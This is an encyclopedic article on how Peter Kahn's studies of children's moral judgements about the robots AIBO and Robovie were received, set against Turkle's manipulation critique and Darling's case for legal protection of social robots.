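# Reception of Peter H. Kahn Jr.'s Research on the Moral Standing of Robots

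## What Kahn's AIBO and Robovie studies found

Peter H. Kahn Jr. is a psychologist at the University of Washington who studies how people, especially children, reason about right and wrong in their treatment of animals, nature and machines. Starting in 2003, he and his colleagues published a series of studies on whether people think a robot can be wronged. One of the two robots they used was AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold for about $1,500. It learned from the people who played with it and could find and kick a ball. The other was Robovie, a humanoid on wheels with two arms and a movable head, from the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute in Japan. *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, reports the most ambitious of the studies, in which 90 children watched an experimenter shut Robovie in a closet as it protested.

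Writers on robot ethics disagree about what such results show. Some consider them relevant to the moral status that robots have or will come to have, while others think they show only what a clever design can make people feel. The interpretation depends largely on exactly what the psychologists asked, because the answers vary widely with the question.

An entity has moral standing, or moral status, if it can itself be wronged, so that others owe it some consideration for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, whoever owns it, while someone who smashes a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Ascribed standing is the moral standing that people grant an entity through their words or behavior, whether or not it has any. Kahn's group measured ascribed standing, and their methods could not have measured actual moral standing.

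Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007), in *What is a human?*, separated ontological claims, about what a robot is, from psychological claims, about what people take it to be. They imagined a future robot that looks and behaves almost exactly like a person, and combined the two kinds of claim to get four cases. In two of them people judge correctly: the robot has become human and they believe it has, or it hasn't and they believe it hasn't. In the other two, people either refuse to recognise a robot that has become human or accept as human one that hasn't. Being human requires more than having moral standing, but the distinction applies to both. When a child says it was wrong to lock up Robovie, this is evidence of what the child believes, not of Robovie's moral standing. Kahn and colleagues still thought such beliefs worth studying, and wrote that the psychological question matters at least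 as much as the ontological one for the wellbeing of a society.

### The robot dog

In the earliest of the AIBO studies, *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed 6,438 messages that AIBO owners had posted in online discussion forums. They found talk of AIBO as a piece of technology (75%), as something with mental states (60%) and as a social companion (59%). Talk of moral standing was much less common, at 12%, the figure that Kahn and colleagues give in the Robovie paper. But when a live television programme showed someone throwing an AIBO into the garbage, one owner wrote of "that poor puppy", and another compared the act to burying puppies in a bag.

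The 12% is hard to compare with the later numbers for two reasons. First, nobody had asked these owners a moral question, so the figure includes only unprompted moral remarks, and an owner who didn't mention AIBO's rights wasn't necessarily denying them. Second, the category combined statements that AIBO had rights, deserved respect or could receive care with statements that it could be held responsible or blamed, and thinking a robot can be blamed is different from thinking it can be wronged.

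In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children* (2004), Kahn, Friedman and colleagues next interviewed 80 children, aged from just under three to just over six, in 45-minute sessions while they played with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. To keep the sessions short, the researchers randomly split the children into two groups and asked only one group the moral questions, such as whether it was OK to hit AIBO or to leave it alone for a week. Averaged over those questions, the children granted AIBO moral standing in 63% of their answers.

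The stuffed dog got 67%.

That result makes it hard to read the 63% as a discovery about robots. The figures for mental states were also close (66% for AIBO, 64% for the stuffed dog). The obvious explanation is that small children play along with an interviewer about a robot just as they do about a plush toy. Kahn and colleagues replied that the children behaved differently towards the two. Children tried to get AIBO to respond to them 683 times, against 180 for the stuffed dog. They were rough with the stuffed dog 184 times and with AIBO 39 times, and they shrank back from AIBO 143 times and from the stuffed dog once. So the children did see a difference, but it may have been that AIBO moves by itself and might do something, which is a good reason to be gentle with it or keep clear of it whether or not one thinks it can be wronged. Kahn and colleagues themselves doubted that the attachment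 had much moral substance. They compared it to weeping when a tow truck takes one's old car to the junkyard, and called that a "derivative" form of caring.

Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) next made a harder comparison with older children. In *Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, 72 children aged 7 to 15 spent time with AIBO and with a live Australian Shepherd. On the moral questions, 86% granted standing to the live dog and 76% to AIBO. *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), a doctoral dissertation that Kahn supervised, reports from the same comparison that only 21% called AIBO alive, while all of them called the real dog alive. Yet according to a summary in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the children were no more likely to approve of hitting the robot than of hitting the dog.

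The most striking result of the AIBO work, that 76% of children granted the robot moral standing, is also the one the researchers trusted least. When Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) brought the three studies together in *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, they wrote that the finding on moral standing "remained difficult to interpret". Two of the five questions behind it asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it if the child no longer liked it. The researchers scored "not OK" as granting moral standing, but plenty of people would say the same about an expensive computer because destroying it would be a waste. Shen adds that a child might just expect angry parents. A child could answer "not OK" for either reason without thinking that AIBO can be wronged, and would still have counted towards the 76%.

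Kahn and colleagues described the general problem in 2007. People may well say that it is not all right to take a baseball bat to a humanoid robot, but when pressed for a reason, they may cite concern for the owner, the robot's price, or what the violence would do to the person swinging the bat. Almost any question about harming a machine involves human interests like these, and the Robovie study was an attempt to exclude them.

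### Robovie and the closet

The 90 children in the 2012 study were 9, 12 and 15 years old, thirty of each age, half of them boys. Each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie. The robot greeted the child by name, shook hands, talked about the coral in the laboratory's aquarium and asked for help with a ball that blocked its way. It also complimented the child but got the colour of the child's shoes wrong, and it asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. Hidden operators controlled the robot, a technique psychologists call the Wizard of Oz method. When an interviewer later raised the possibility that a person at a computer had been running the robot, 81% of the children rejected it.

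The paper takes its title from the next scene. A second experimenter interrupted a guessing game between Robovie and the child and told the robot that it would have to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie protested that this wasn't fair, because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that this didn't matter to Robovie, which was just a robot. Robovie said that it did matter, that the remark had hurt its feelings and, at the closet door, that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in anyway. A 50-minute interview with the child followed.

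Asked whether it had been all right to put Robovie in the closet, 54% of the children said that it had not. This was the same sort of bare answer that had caused the difficulty with AIBO, so Kahn and colleagues borrowed a stricter standard from the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his school, who study how children tell moral rules from mere conventions. A child typically thinks it wrong to call a teacher by her first name, but drops the objection for a school in another country that allows it. The same child thinks it wrong to start a fight with a smaller child, and goes on thinking so whatever the other school permits. On this approach an answer counts as a moral judgement only if it passes three tests:

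- The child condemns the act. For the closet, 54% did.
- The child still condemns it among people who do it all the time. The interviewer asked about New Guinea, supposing that people there routinely put robots in closets, and 47% said that it would not be all right there either.
- The child gives a moral reason on Robovie's behalf, such as unfairness to it or harm to its feelings. Here the figure was 44%.

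Each test alone lowers the pass rate by only a few percentage points, but different children failed different tests, and 31% (about 28 of 90) passed all three.

Kahn and colleagues asked the same questions about a person and about a broom. Every child thought it fine to put a broom in a closet, so the children weren't objecting to closets themselves. When asked about a person, 98% objected and 74% passed all three tests for a full moral judgement. Presumably few of the roughly one quarter who did not pass think humans lack moral standing, so the tests are strict enough to miss some real moral conviction. The 31% therefore looks less small when compared with 74% rather than 100%, though it is still less than half of the human figure.

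There is another reason for some caution about the 31%. Robovie's lines had supplied both of the main reasons, unfairness and hurt feelings, a few minutes before the interviewer asked for one. A child who repeated them passed the third test. (The child had also heard the experimenter's case for the other side, so the script wasn't wholly one-sided.)

In the rest of the interview, two questions about ownership drew on the literature on animal rights, and two about voting and wages drew on the rights that prisoners lose while keeping their claim to humane treatment. Four more concerned aliens. Severson and Kahn had devised the alien questions to exclude human interests from a study of how children value nature. In the Robovie version, aliens land on an Earth with robots like Robovie but no people, and the child judges what the aliens do to the robots. The table gives the percentage of children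 who took Robovie's side on the main questions.

| Answer in Robovie's favour | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| A person cannot own it | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| A person cannot sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| It should have a vote for US president | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
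| It should get pay for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Aliens should not leave it in a warehouse for years | 87 | 80 | 50 | 72 |
| Aliens should not make it their maid | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
| Aliens should not sell it | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| Aliens should not crush it for recycling | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

The strangest result in the table is the jump on selling. Only 11% of the children thought that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% thought that aliens should not. If the alien questions work as intended, most children do grant the robot some standing, and ordinary human property rights had been masking it. But Kahn and colleagues had already pointed out in 2007 that the story makes the robots fully independent of people, which no real robot is, so a child may be granting standing to an imaginary race of free robots and not to the machine in the closet. The scoring is also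 weaker for the alien questions, because a plain "not all right" counted in Robovie's favour whatever the child's reason. A child who dislikes waste can object to crushing a working robot even when no human owns it.

The children did not treat Robovie as a person. Nearly all of them thought it acceptable to own and sell it, including many who had just objected to its being put in the closet. But they did not treat it as a mere object either. When asked whether Robovie was alive, 38% would not say either yes or no, and Kahn and his colleagues speculated that such robots might be a new category of being.

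### The fifteen-year-olds

Kahn and colleagues combined the answers into three scales. Four questions measured how far a child saw Robovie as a "mental other", six as a "social other" and fourteen as a "moral other", their label for an entity that a person treats as having moral standing. The 15-year-olds scored lower than the younger children on all three. They averaged 5.6 out of 14 on the moral scale, compared with 8.6 for the 9- and 12-year-olds combined. Kahn and colleagues warned against concluding that children simply grow out of these views, because more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as "a mental, social, and partly moral other".

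The paper's numbers only weakly support this claim. The social part is better supported, since 60% of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie could be their friend and 77% that they might like its company if they were lonely. Support for the mental part depends on which mental traits one counts. Seventy per cent called Robovie intelligent, but only 46% thought that it could be sad and 43% that it had feelings, which would presumably matter most to whether it can be wronged. On the moral questions, 37% objected to Robovie being put in the closet and 33% gave a moral reason. A majority of 15-year-olds sided with Robovie on five of the fourteen questions on the moral scale, three about the interrupted game and two about the aliens.

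These majorities are on separate questions, but the claim is that the same teenagers held all three views at once. A cluster analysis provides better evidence for that, because it sorted the children into four groups by their overall pattern of answers. Two groups scored high on both the mental and the social scale, one with high moral scores and the other with moderate ones. The children in these two groups fit the description, and they include 12 of the 30 15-year-olds and 45 of the 60 younger children. Another 14 of the 15-year-olds were in a group with moderate to low scores on all three scales. The remaining four scored high on the moral scale but not on the other two. Adding them to the 12 gives 16 out of 30, just over half, but these four did not see much of a mind or a companion in Robovie.

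The scales counted every hesitant or conditional answer as a no, so an undecided teenager scored the same as a sceptic. The spread of the moral scores also suggests that the average hides a split, with some 15-year-olds granting Robovie a great deal of moral standing and more of them granting it very little. "A substantial minority" would have been a safe description of the first group. The study had no adult group, so it cannot settle whether that minority shrinks further with age, and Kahn and colleagues allow that adolescents may be the most sceptical age group.

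Shen, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, later argued that the closet scene had understated children's moral views. Children take unfairness and hurt feelings less seriously than physical harm, and the 74% for a human being suggests that the scene did not elicit the full strength of their moral views even about people. She also considered it a limitation that Robovie, controlled by two operators, did things no robot of the day could do on its own. So Shen ran a new study with 120 children, aged 8 to 9 and 14 to 15, using an inexpensive, commercially available humanoid robot that worked without hidden operators and often misunderstood what people said to it. Half of the children met the robot and half met the same character on a phone screen. At the end, an accomplice of the experimenter lost patience and hit it with a book. Under the same three tests, a majority judged that hitting the robot violated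 a moral obligation, and children were more likely to judge this of the robot than of the character on the screen. The younger children again did so more often than the teenagers.

This is better evidence than the closet scene that many children sincerely believe a robot has some moral standing, since the robot was less impressive and the standard was no lower. It also suggests that the 31% applies only to one mild offence and isn't a fixed measure of how many children think a robot can be wronged.

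### How widely writers have taken the studies up

The Robovie paper by Kahn and colleagues, published in a journal of developmental psychology, had 369 citations in the Scopus database by October 2026. That count doesn't separate citations by philosophers arguing about moral status from those by psychologists and engineers with other interests.

For *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities for the names of influential authors. Kahn's name appeared in 27 of them (10.0%). The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who hold that moral standing arises within relations, appeared in 24.6% and 28.5%, excluding each author's own publications. Harris did not check the matches by hand, so some of the 27 may be passing mentions or refer to a different Kahn. Harris also found that researchers in this field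 often seemed unaware of colleagues working on the same questions. Kahn's figures are consistent with this, since nine in ten of the publications do not mention him, although he had asked children whether artificial entities deserve moral consideration.

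## Turkle and the charge of manipulation by design

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), answered Kahn in a journal issue he had helped edit. Kahn and MacDorman (2007), in *Psychological Benchmarks of Human–Robot Interaction*, brought together eight papers on how to judge whether a robot deals successfully with people. In the first, Kahn and colleagues separated what a robot is from what people take it to be. Turkle's paper, the last of the eight, disputes that article by name.

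### Authenticity without sentience

Kahn and colleagues had proposed nine benchmarks, basic features of human life that researchers could look for in people's dealings with robots. The ninth, "authenticity of relation", came from the philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished treating another as a thing to use (an "I-It" relationship) from meeting another with one's whole being ("I-You"). Kahn and colleagues thought it unclear whether Buber would say a person could have an I-You relationship with a humanlike robot, since he believed that technology for using the world tends to weaken the power to relate. But if such robots are like people, at least psychologically, the relationship might be possible, perhaps in one of the partial forms that Buber allowed with animals and plants.

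Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, objected that on this account a robot could achieve authenticity without sentience. For her, a relationship is authentic only if the other party can really feel and share what it expresses. Her argument has four steps:

1. Trust, care and love are words for relationships in which every party can feel them.
2. Present robots feel nothing. Paro, a robot seal for nursing homes, "understands nothing, senses nothing, and cares nothing" for the person stroking it.
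3. People respond as if they were in a relationship anyway, because the robot makes eye contact or follows them around the room. Turkle calls such behaviours "Darwinian buttons": humans evolved in a world where they never had to tell real relationships from simulated ones.
4. So the feeling of a relationship with a robot is evidence of human susceptibility, and of nothing in the robot.

Kahn and colleagues could accept most of this. They had asked only what people would make of robots, setting aside what robots can feel. They had also written only that an I-You relationship with a robot might be possible, which is a weaker claim than the one Turkle attributes to them. Buber's view helps them more than it helps her, because he thought a person could stand in a partial I-You relation to a plant, which cannot reply. But Turkle's use of "authentic" is closer to the ordinary meaning, since most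 people who hear that a relationship is authentic will assume that both parties are in it.

Turkle allowed that researchers could measure such benchmarks if they carefully defined them as feelings that robots elicit in people, and she even suggested adding trust and love to the list. But she doubted that people would keep to such a careful definition. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, had defined the field as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Over the decades, people dropped the "if" in common speech, and Turkle expected them to drop the qualification about caring robots too.

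Her subject here is companionship, and she does not take up whether a robot can be wronged. But the argument transfers easily. If eye contact makes people feel cared for whether or not the robot cares, then a protest can make them feel that they have wronged it whether or not it can be wronged. Ascribed standing would then be no evidence of actual standing. (It would not be evidence against it either. The same buttons work when another person looks at us, and that person does have a mind.)

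Turkle's best evidence that the response is hard to suppress comes from a 2001 study with Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Thirty children aged 5 to 13 treated Cog as a creature with needs and fussed over its broken arm. Cog's principal developer, Brian Scassellati, then spent half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for Cog's attention again. Turkle compares this to seeing a scan of someone's brain, which does not stop us from relating to that person. The comparison is fair, but it also implies that seeing a robot's mechanism can't by itself disprove that the robot has feelings, since a brain scan doesn't disprove a person's.

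AIBO appears in the article mainly as one of the machines in Turkle's own fieldwork, which she began in 1997. She cites Kahn's AIBO study with preschool children only once, to support the claim that computers have changed how children talk about what is alive, and does not discuss its moral findings. Her nursing-home cases come from a 2006 Connection Science paper she wrote with Taggart, Kidd and Dasté, and they involve Paro and a robotic baby doll. One resident, Ruth, whose son had broken off contact with her, decided that Paro was sad too and comforted it.

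Kahn's preschool study would have complicated Turkle's case. She distinguishes sharply between teddy bears, onto which children project feelings, and robots, which demand a response by crying or asking for a hug. The preschoolers hardly distinguished between AIBO and the stuffed dog when answering moral questions, though they behaved differently towards the two.

Turkle developed the argument in her book *Alone Together* (2011). According to Shen's summary, she argues there that people respond to such machines as if the machines had emotions, which they do not and cannot have. The claim that they cannot goes further than her 2007 article, which left open whether robots might one day deserve the feelings they arouse. More recently she has extended the criticism to chatbots, which she says offer "artificial intimacy". This took little adjustment, since the first example in the 2007 article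 is Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks back into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was disturbed that students confided in it, because he thought it could win trust only by tricking them.

### The scripted plea

Weizenbaum's complaint is an early form of the charge of manipulation by design, which is that a machine's makers have it show signs of feeling so that people respond with care its real nature may not warrant. Turkle wrote five years before the Robovie study appeared, but it is hard to think of an experiment that the charge fits better. Kahn and colleagues arranged the session as nine social exchanges, each meant to draw the child further into a relationship with the robot, and only then had it ordered into the closet. They wrote its protests around unfairness and psychological harm because moral philosophers and psychologists treat both as central moral reasons.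 81% of the children rejected the idea that a person was controlling the robot.

The researchers said they hid the control so that Robovie could behave like a robot of the future and every child would have nearly the same session. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but they mean that the children were judging a machine that did not exist. The children were right in one respect, because there was real intelligence behind Robovie's well-timed replies, though it belonged to two people in the next room.

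The script also seems to have influenced the children's answers. When they explained why it was wrong to shut Robovie away, they appealed to its welfare about as often as they did to a person's (50% and 55%), but they appealed to fairness more often for Robovie (35%) than for a person (10%). Robovie had complained aloud of unfairness, whereas the hypothetical person had made no complaint. The children had also watched Robovie lose its turn in a game, so the complaint may not explain the whole gap.

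A cleaner test keeps the machine the same and removes the plea. Freier (2008), who also co-wrote the Robovie paper, did this in *Children attribute moral standing to a personified agent*, with 60 children aged 8 and 9 and a humanlike character on a screen. Each child played tic-tac-toe with the character, then watched a researcher play it and call it stupid for a poor move. In one condition the character objected that the insult had hurt its feelings and that it deserved respect, and in the other it did not object. According to Shen, 90% of the children who heard the objection judged the insult a moral violation, against 47% of those who did not. Freier did not require a moral reason, so his 90% is not comparable with the 31% who passed all three tests in the closet study.

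A line of dialogue nearly doubled the number of children who saw a moral wrong. When a person says "that hurt my feelings," it is sensible to take it as evidence of hurt feelings, because people seldom say it when nothing is the matter. Freier's character would have said it whether or not it was hurt. The core of the manipulation charge is that the children applied a good rule to a machine built in a way that makes the rule fail. But 47% of the children saw a wrong even without the plea. Turkle could reply that a human face and voice trigger such reactions too.

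Shen's own study used no hidden operators. An accomplice hit either a robot or an iPhone on a stand that ran the same program with the same face and voice. The robot, which she called Momo, was a foot-high toy with an iPhone for a head. It danced and told a silly joke. Before the blow, the accomplice asked "How are you?" five times and got the wrong answer each time. After the blow, Momo looked dazed and reported some memory corruption.

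The table gives the percentage of children who judged that the blow violated a moral obligation. The broad scoring counts the robot's emotions, including "artificial" ones, as a moral reason. The narrow scoring counts only traditional reasons such as harm and unfairness.

| Age and scoring | Robot | Same character on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 9, broad | 93 | 47 |
| 8 to 9, narrow | 77 | 47 |
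| 14 to 15, broad | 43 | 17 |
| 14 to 15, narrow | 30 | 13 |

All the differences between robot and phone except the last are statistically significant. Leaving out every appeal to physical harm did not change the robot's figures, so the children were not simply worried about dents. They were more likely to believe that the blow had hurt Momo's feelings when Momo had a body, although the program that would have had those feelings was the same. This supports Turkle, because a plastic body with wheels seems to be another button. Shen suggests, more charitably, that a body with sensors is open to the world in more ways, so a blow may seem to reach the robot more directly.

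Another result is harder to reconcile with Turkle's argument. Unlike Robovie, Momo never said that anything had hurt its feelings, and reported only damage to its memory. Yet of the younger children who condemned the blow to the robot on the broad scoring, 71% cited psychological harm. They cannot have been repeating a plea, because Momo did not make one, although it did make a face.

Some of the children also knew that they were talking about a program. Ten of the 28 younger children and 7 of the 13 teenagers who condemned the blow appealed to what Shen calls artificial emotion. One said that Momo "has feelings like programmed into it" and that being mean to it would still make it sad. Shen offers this as an answer to *Alone Together*, because these children based their moral judgement on what they took the technology to be. It answers the charge that they had forgotten that Momo was programmed,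 but Turkle's original question was whether programmed sadness is sadness, and a child's confidence does not settle that. Shen also found that experience with smartphones, robots and computers made no significant difference to who condemned the blow, so unfamiliarity with technology is a poor explanation.

### Were the children pretending?

All of this assumes that the children meant what they said. The psychologist Herbert Clark argued in a 2008 keynote address that people who talk to robots are joining in a pretence, much as an audience becomes involved with characters on a stage. Kahn and colleagues added an example to illustrate his point: nobody tells the actor playing King Lear that he has misjudged his youngest daughter. If Clark is right, Robovie did not manipulate anyone, and the study did not measure ascribed standing. Turkle sides with Kahn here. She once assumed that Eliza's users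 were only talking as if to a person, but came to suspect that they were not pretending.

Kahn and colleagues gave three replies. First, the children mostly kept to their views for over an hour, even when the interviewer pressed them for clearer reasons. Second, what the children said matched what they did. These two replies have limited force, since a child absorbed in a game can keep it up for an hour and might hug a robot as part of it.

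The third reply is an experiment by Severson, a co-author of the Robovie paper, with a robot dinosaur named Pleo. When a child said Pleo had some quality, Severson asked directly whether the child had to pretend it did. According to Kahn and colleagues, the answers showed that children were pretending about comparison objects such as a stuffed dog, but not about Pleo. Shen, another co-author, instead reports that pretence did not differ significantly between Pleo and any of the four comparisons, including the stuffed animal. This surprised Severson, who concluded that her method had probably not drawn out the children's tendency to pretend.

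On Shen's account, the experiment no longer shows that the question can reveal when a child is pretending. It still gives Kahn some support, because children credited the stuffed animal with very little, while 60% of their answers on psychological qualities and 55% on moral ones favoured Pleo. If the children had been pretending, they would presumably have credited the stuffed animal with just as much.

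Severson and Carlson (2010) distinguish imagining as a way of understanding what others feel from imagining in make-believe. A child who pictures how the closet looks to Robovie may be doing the former and be quite sincere. In the more recent *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom report three studies with 415 participants in which children generally granted robots moral standing. With age, they tended to deny that robots have experiences, and they also ascribed less moral standing to them. That is what one would expect if the moral answers depend on a real belief about feelings.

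Kahn and colleagues accepted that some people might still be pretending. They compared a person who talks for years about a robot's moral standing without believing in it to a minister who preaches God's love every Sunday but privately doubts it. They thought such cases would be rare and admitted that it is hard to know how to detect them.

### What designers should do

Kahn shares much of Turkle's worry. Near the end of the Robovie paper, he and his colleagues imagine a robot that looks after an eight-year-old every day after school. If it fetches water and plays whatever game the child demands, the child gets used to having a servant and misses the quarrelling and compromise through which children learn to treat each other as equals. A child who mistreats robots might also go on to mistreat people. Perhaps the robot should push back, as Robovie did, but then its designers have built in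 a claim to human qualities, such as moral standing, that robots "currently do not and arguably can never have". Kahn and his colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle in support, and acknowledge that Robovie was a robot of this kind.

They found both designs problematic and had no easy answer. They suggested only that people keep describing what is best in human life, including the authentic relations Buber wrote about, and hold technologists to it. In 2007 authenticity had been a goal for relations between people and robots. Here it is something that people have with each other and that robots might displace, which is much closer to Turkle's view. Kahn also told the University of Washington that corporations "will go with the design that makes the most money", which is not necessarily best for children.

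The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that because people design and own robots, they decide whether a robot ever has a moral claim on anyone, and that they should not make one that does or that invites such concern. By this standard, nobody should sell a robot that pleads as Robovie did. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, lists her among those who oppose moral consideration for machines because of the damage it could do to human society.

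Gunkel replies that people will respond socially to machines whatever their designers intend. He does not use Kahn's work to support this (his 2018 article on robot rights does not cite Kahn), but he could have cited Freier's experiment, in which 47% of the children showed moral concern even for a silent character. The same experiment suggests that Gunkel's point does not fully answer Bryson. Leaving out the character's plea cut the figure by almost half, so designers have a great deal of control over the response even if they cannot eliminate it.

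Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, propose that artificial entities should elicit emotional reactions that fit their capacities and moral status, or lack of it. Schwitzgebel traces the idea to a brief proposal he and Mara Garza made in 2015. Unlike Bryson's proposal, the policy rules out errors in both directions, both making a machine without moral standing beg and making one with moral standing look like an appliance. If Kahn and colleagues are right about present robots, Robovie's plea violates the policy.

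Schwitzgebel's policy is difficult to apply because somebody has to know the machine's moral status. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, raises this objection and pairs the policy with another of his, to avoid as far as possible creating systems whose moral standing is radically unclear. The first policy gives clear advice for a foot-high toy that answers the wrong question five times in a row, because there is little uncertainty about the toy's moral status.

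But the advice addresses only half of Kahn's dilemma. A robot nanny that showed no feelings and obeyed every order would satisfy Schwitzgebel and Sebo if it really had no moral standing, but Kahn feared that such a robot would teach a child to expect servants. A designer could try to avoid both problems with a robot that insists on taking turns but never says its feelings are hurt. Neither Freier nor Shen tested such a robot, and it is unclear whether children would learn any respect from it or just find it annoying.

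## Darling and protecting robots for people's sake

Turkle treats people's feelings for robots as a weakness that robots exploit. Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab who trained in law and economics, starts from the same feelings, and cites Turkle on how strong they are. But she asks whether they might one day give the law a reason to protect robots. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, made the argument in a conference paper and a shorter article, and it became a book chapter in 2016. It runs roughly as follows:

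1. People respond to social robots as if they were alive, even when they know better. This happens even with robots that nobody designed to be sociable. A US colonel called off a test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg.
2. Design strengthens the response. People get attached to cars and phones too, but much more to a machine that reacts to touch and signals emotion.
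3. Violence towards such robots therefore feels wrong to many people, and it may coarsen those who commit it.
4. So there may be good reason for limited legal protection, modelled on animal cruelty law, although robots feel nothing.

Darling gives two reasons for protecting robots indirectly, that is, for the sake of the people affected by how robots are treated. The first is that people want to protect what they relate to, and the law often reflects this. Americans object to slaughtering horses for meat but not cows, though no biological difference justifies the distinction, and few people cared about saving whales until they heard recordings of whale song. The second is that violence towards robots could make people worse. Evidence for this second reason is much harder to get, because it has to show what happens to people afterwards, whereas the first requires evidence only of what they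 feel.

The comparison with animal law has an obvious weakness. Horses, cows and whales can all suffer, so sentiment has only affected which animals get protection among those that already had a claim to it. Darling anticipates this objection and grants that one might not want laws to follow sentiment at all. Still, the law also protects graves and dead bodies, which feel nothing. She also cautions that lawmakers would have to define a social robot, decide what counts as mistreating one, and accept limits on what owners may do with their property. According to the abstract reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Silicon Rights* (2012), the analysis is descriptive and only aims to provide a basis for normative discussion.

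### Where Kahn's findings fit

Darling's article mentions a study of AIBO message boards in which people were dismayed that someone had tossed an AIBO into a garbage can. The article does not name Kahn, but the study is almost certainly *Hardware companions?*, by Friedman, Kahn and Hagman. Darling writes that AIBO owners ascribed "lifelike essences and mental states" to their robots, and the study's abstract uses nearly the same words.

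That finding supports Darling's claim that people respond to robots as if they were alive, but it is weaker support for the claim that violence towards robots feels wrong. The garbage incident was a single event, and the same study found that owners seldom credited AIBO with moral standing, a result her article omits. Kahn's later interviews with children would have been better evidence, because they included direct questions about mistreatment.

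Darling's argument requires only that people ascribe moral standing to robots. It doesn't matter to her how much Robovie's script shaped the children's answers, because she already holds that design strengthens people's feelings toward robots. On her account, Kahn's findings can bear on how people should treat robots without bearing on robots' actual moral status.

### Robovie, the closet and a child watching

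Suppose an experimenter puts Robovie in the closet while a nine-year-old watches. On the properties view, an entity's moral standing depends on what it is or can do, such as whether it can suffer. If Robovie cannot suffer, the experimenter does not wrong it, even if it says it is scared of the dark and whether or not the child is there.

Darling gives the example of a toddler kicking a robotic pet. Parents step in partly because the toy was expensive, but also because the child might go on to kick a cat or another child. In the Robovie case, the child watches an adult ignore a plea. The child might conclude that this is how to treat someone who is frightened, or might be upset. Either would be a reason not to ignore the plea in front of the child. That reason mostly disappears when nobody is watching, and only the act's possible effect on the experimenter remains.

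These two verdicts are compatible, because people can have a reason to keep Robovie out of the closet even if putting it there does not wrong it. Darling's reason depends on what the child learns. If the experimenter opened the door afterwards and explained how Robovie worked, the child might learn to tell a machine's plea from a person's, and Darling's argument would then give little reason to object to the closet. People shut real dogs in crates, so a law modelled on animal cruelty laws would probably not apply anyway.

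### The dinosaur workshop

Darling is best known for a workshop she ran with Hannes Gassert at the Lift conference in Geneva. *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (Darling, 2021), an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, describes the workshop. About 30 people, roughly 25 to 40 years old, split into five groups, and each group got a Pleo, a baby robot dinosaur that whimpers when held up by the tail. The participants named the robots, dressed them in pipe cleaners and paper, and held a fashion show. After about 45 minutes and a coffee break, the organisers announced that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment.

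The participants protested, and no one would do more than tap a robot on the back. One removed her robot's batteries and sheepishly explained that she wanted to spare it the pain. The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet, but everyone refused to use them. One woman was offered the chance to save her own group's Pleo by hammering another. She tried twice and could not go through with it. A man finally took the hatchet to his group's robot after the organisers threatened to destroy all five, and the room fell silent.

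Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, and people who have spent 45 minutes making a hat for a toy may not want to smash it in front of the others, even if it shows no signs of distress. She mentions social dynamics and the robots' price as other possible explanations, though she doubts that price mattered. She also describes a collective willingness to suspend disbelief, which is close to Clark's idea of a shared pretence.

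In the discussion afterwards, everyone agreed that Pleo was an unfeeling machine, and most thought that legal protection for robots would be completely ridiculous. So the people who would not hit the robot also rejected the conclusion that Darling's argument is meant to support. She compares them to people in the early days of the Western animal rights movement, who felt that cruelty was wrong but balked at laws against it. The comparison may prove right, but opposition to a law is weak evidence that people will later want one.

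When a listener at one of Darling's talks asked whether the experiment would have gone the same way with stuffed animals, she cited Turkle's evidence that children distinguish between stuffed animals and robots (Zuckerman, 2013, *Kate Darling on robot ethics*). Kahn's preschool study supports her answer for the children's behaviour but not for their moral judgements.

### Robots as a kind of animal

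Darling had already compared robots with animals in her 2012 article, to show that the law follows people's feelings. In *The New Breed*, she makes the comparison a general way of thinking about robots. People who compare robots with humans tend to assume that robots will replace humans. In Behavioral Scientist's *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling points out that nobody worries that an uncle's new dog will replace his human relationships. She adds that robots aren't exactly like animals either, and calls robots a new type of supplemental relationship.

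Kahn had also compared robot pets with real ones, and was less optimistic. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, he said that children's relationships with robotic pets would be only "partially moral", because a real animal's needs teach a child that their own desires do not always come first. Darling's uncle still has his friends after he gets a dog, but that comparison does not address Kahn's worry about a child who gets a robot instead of a dog.

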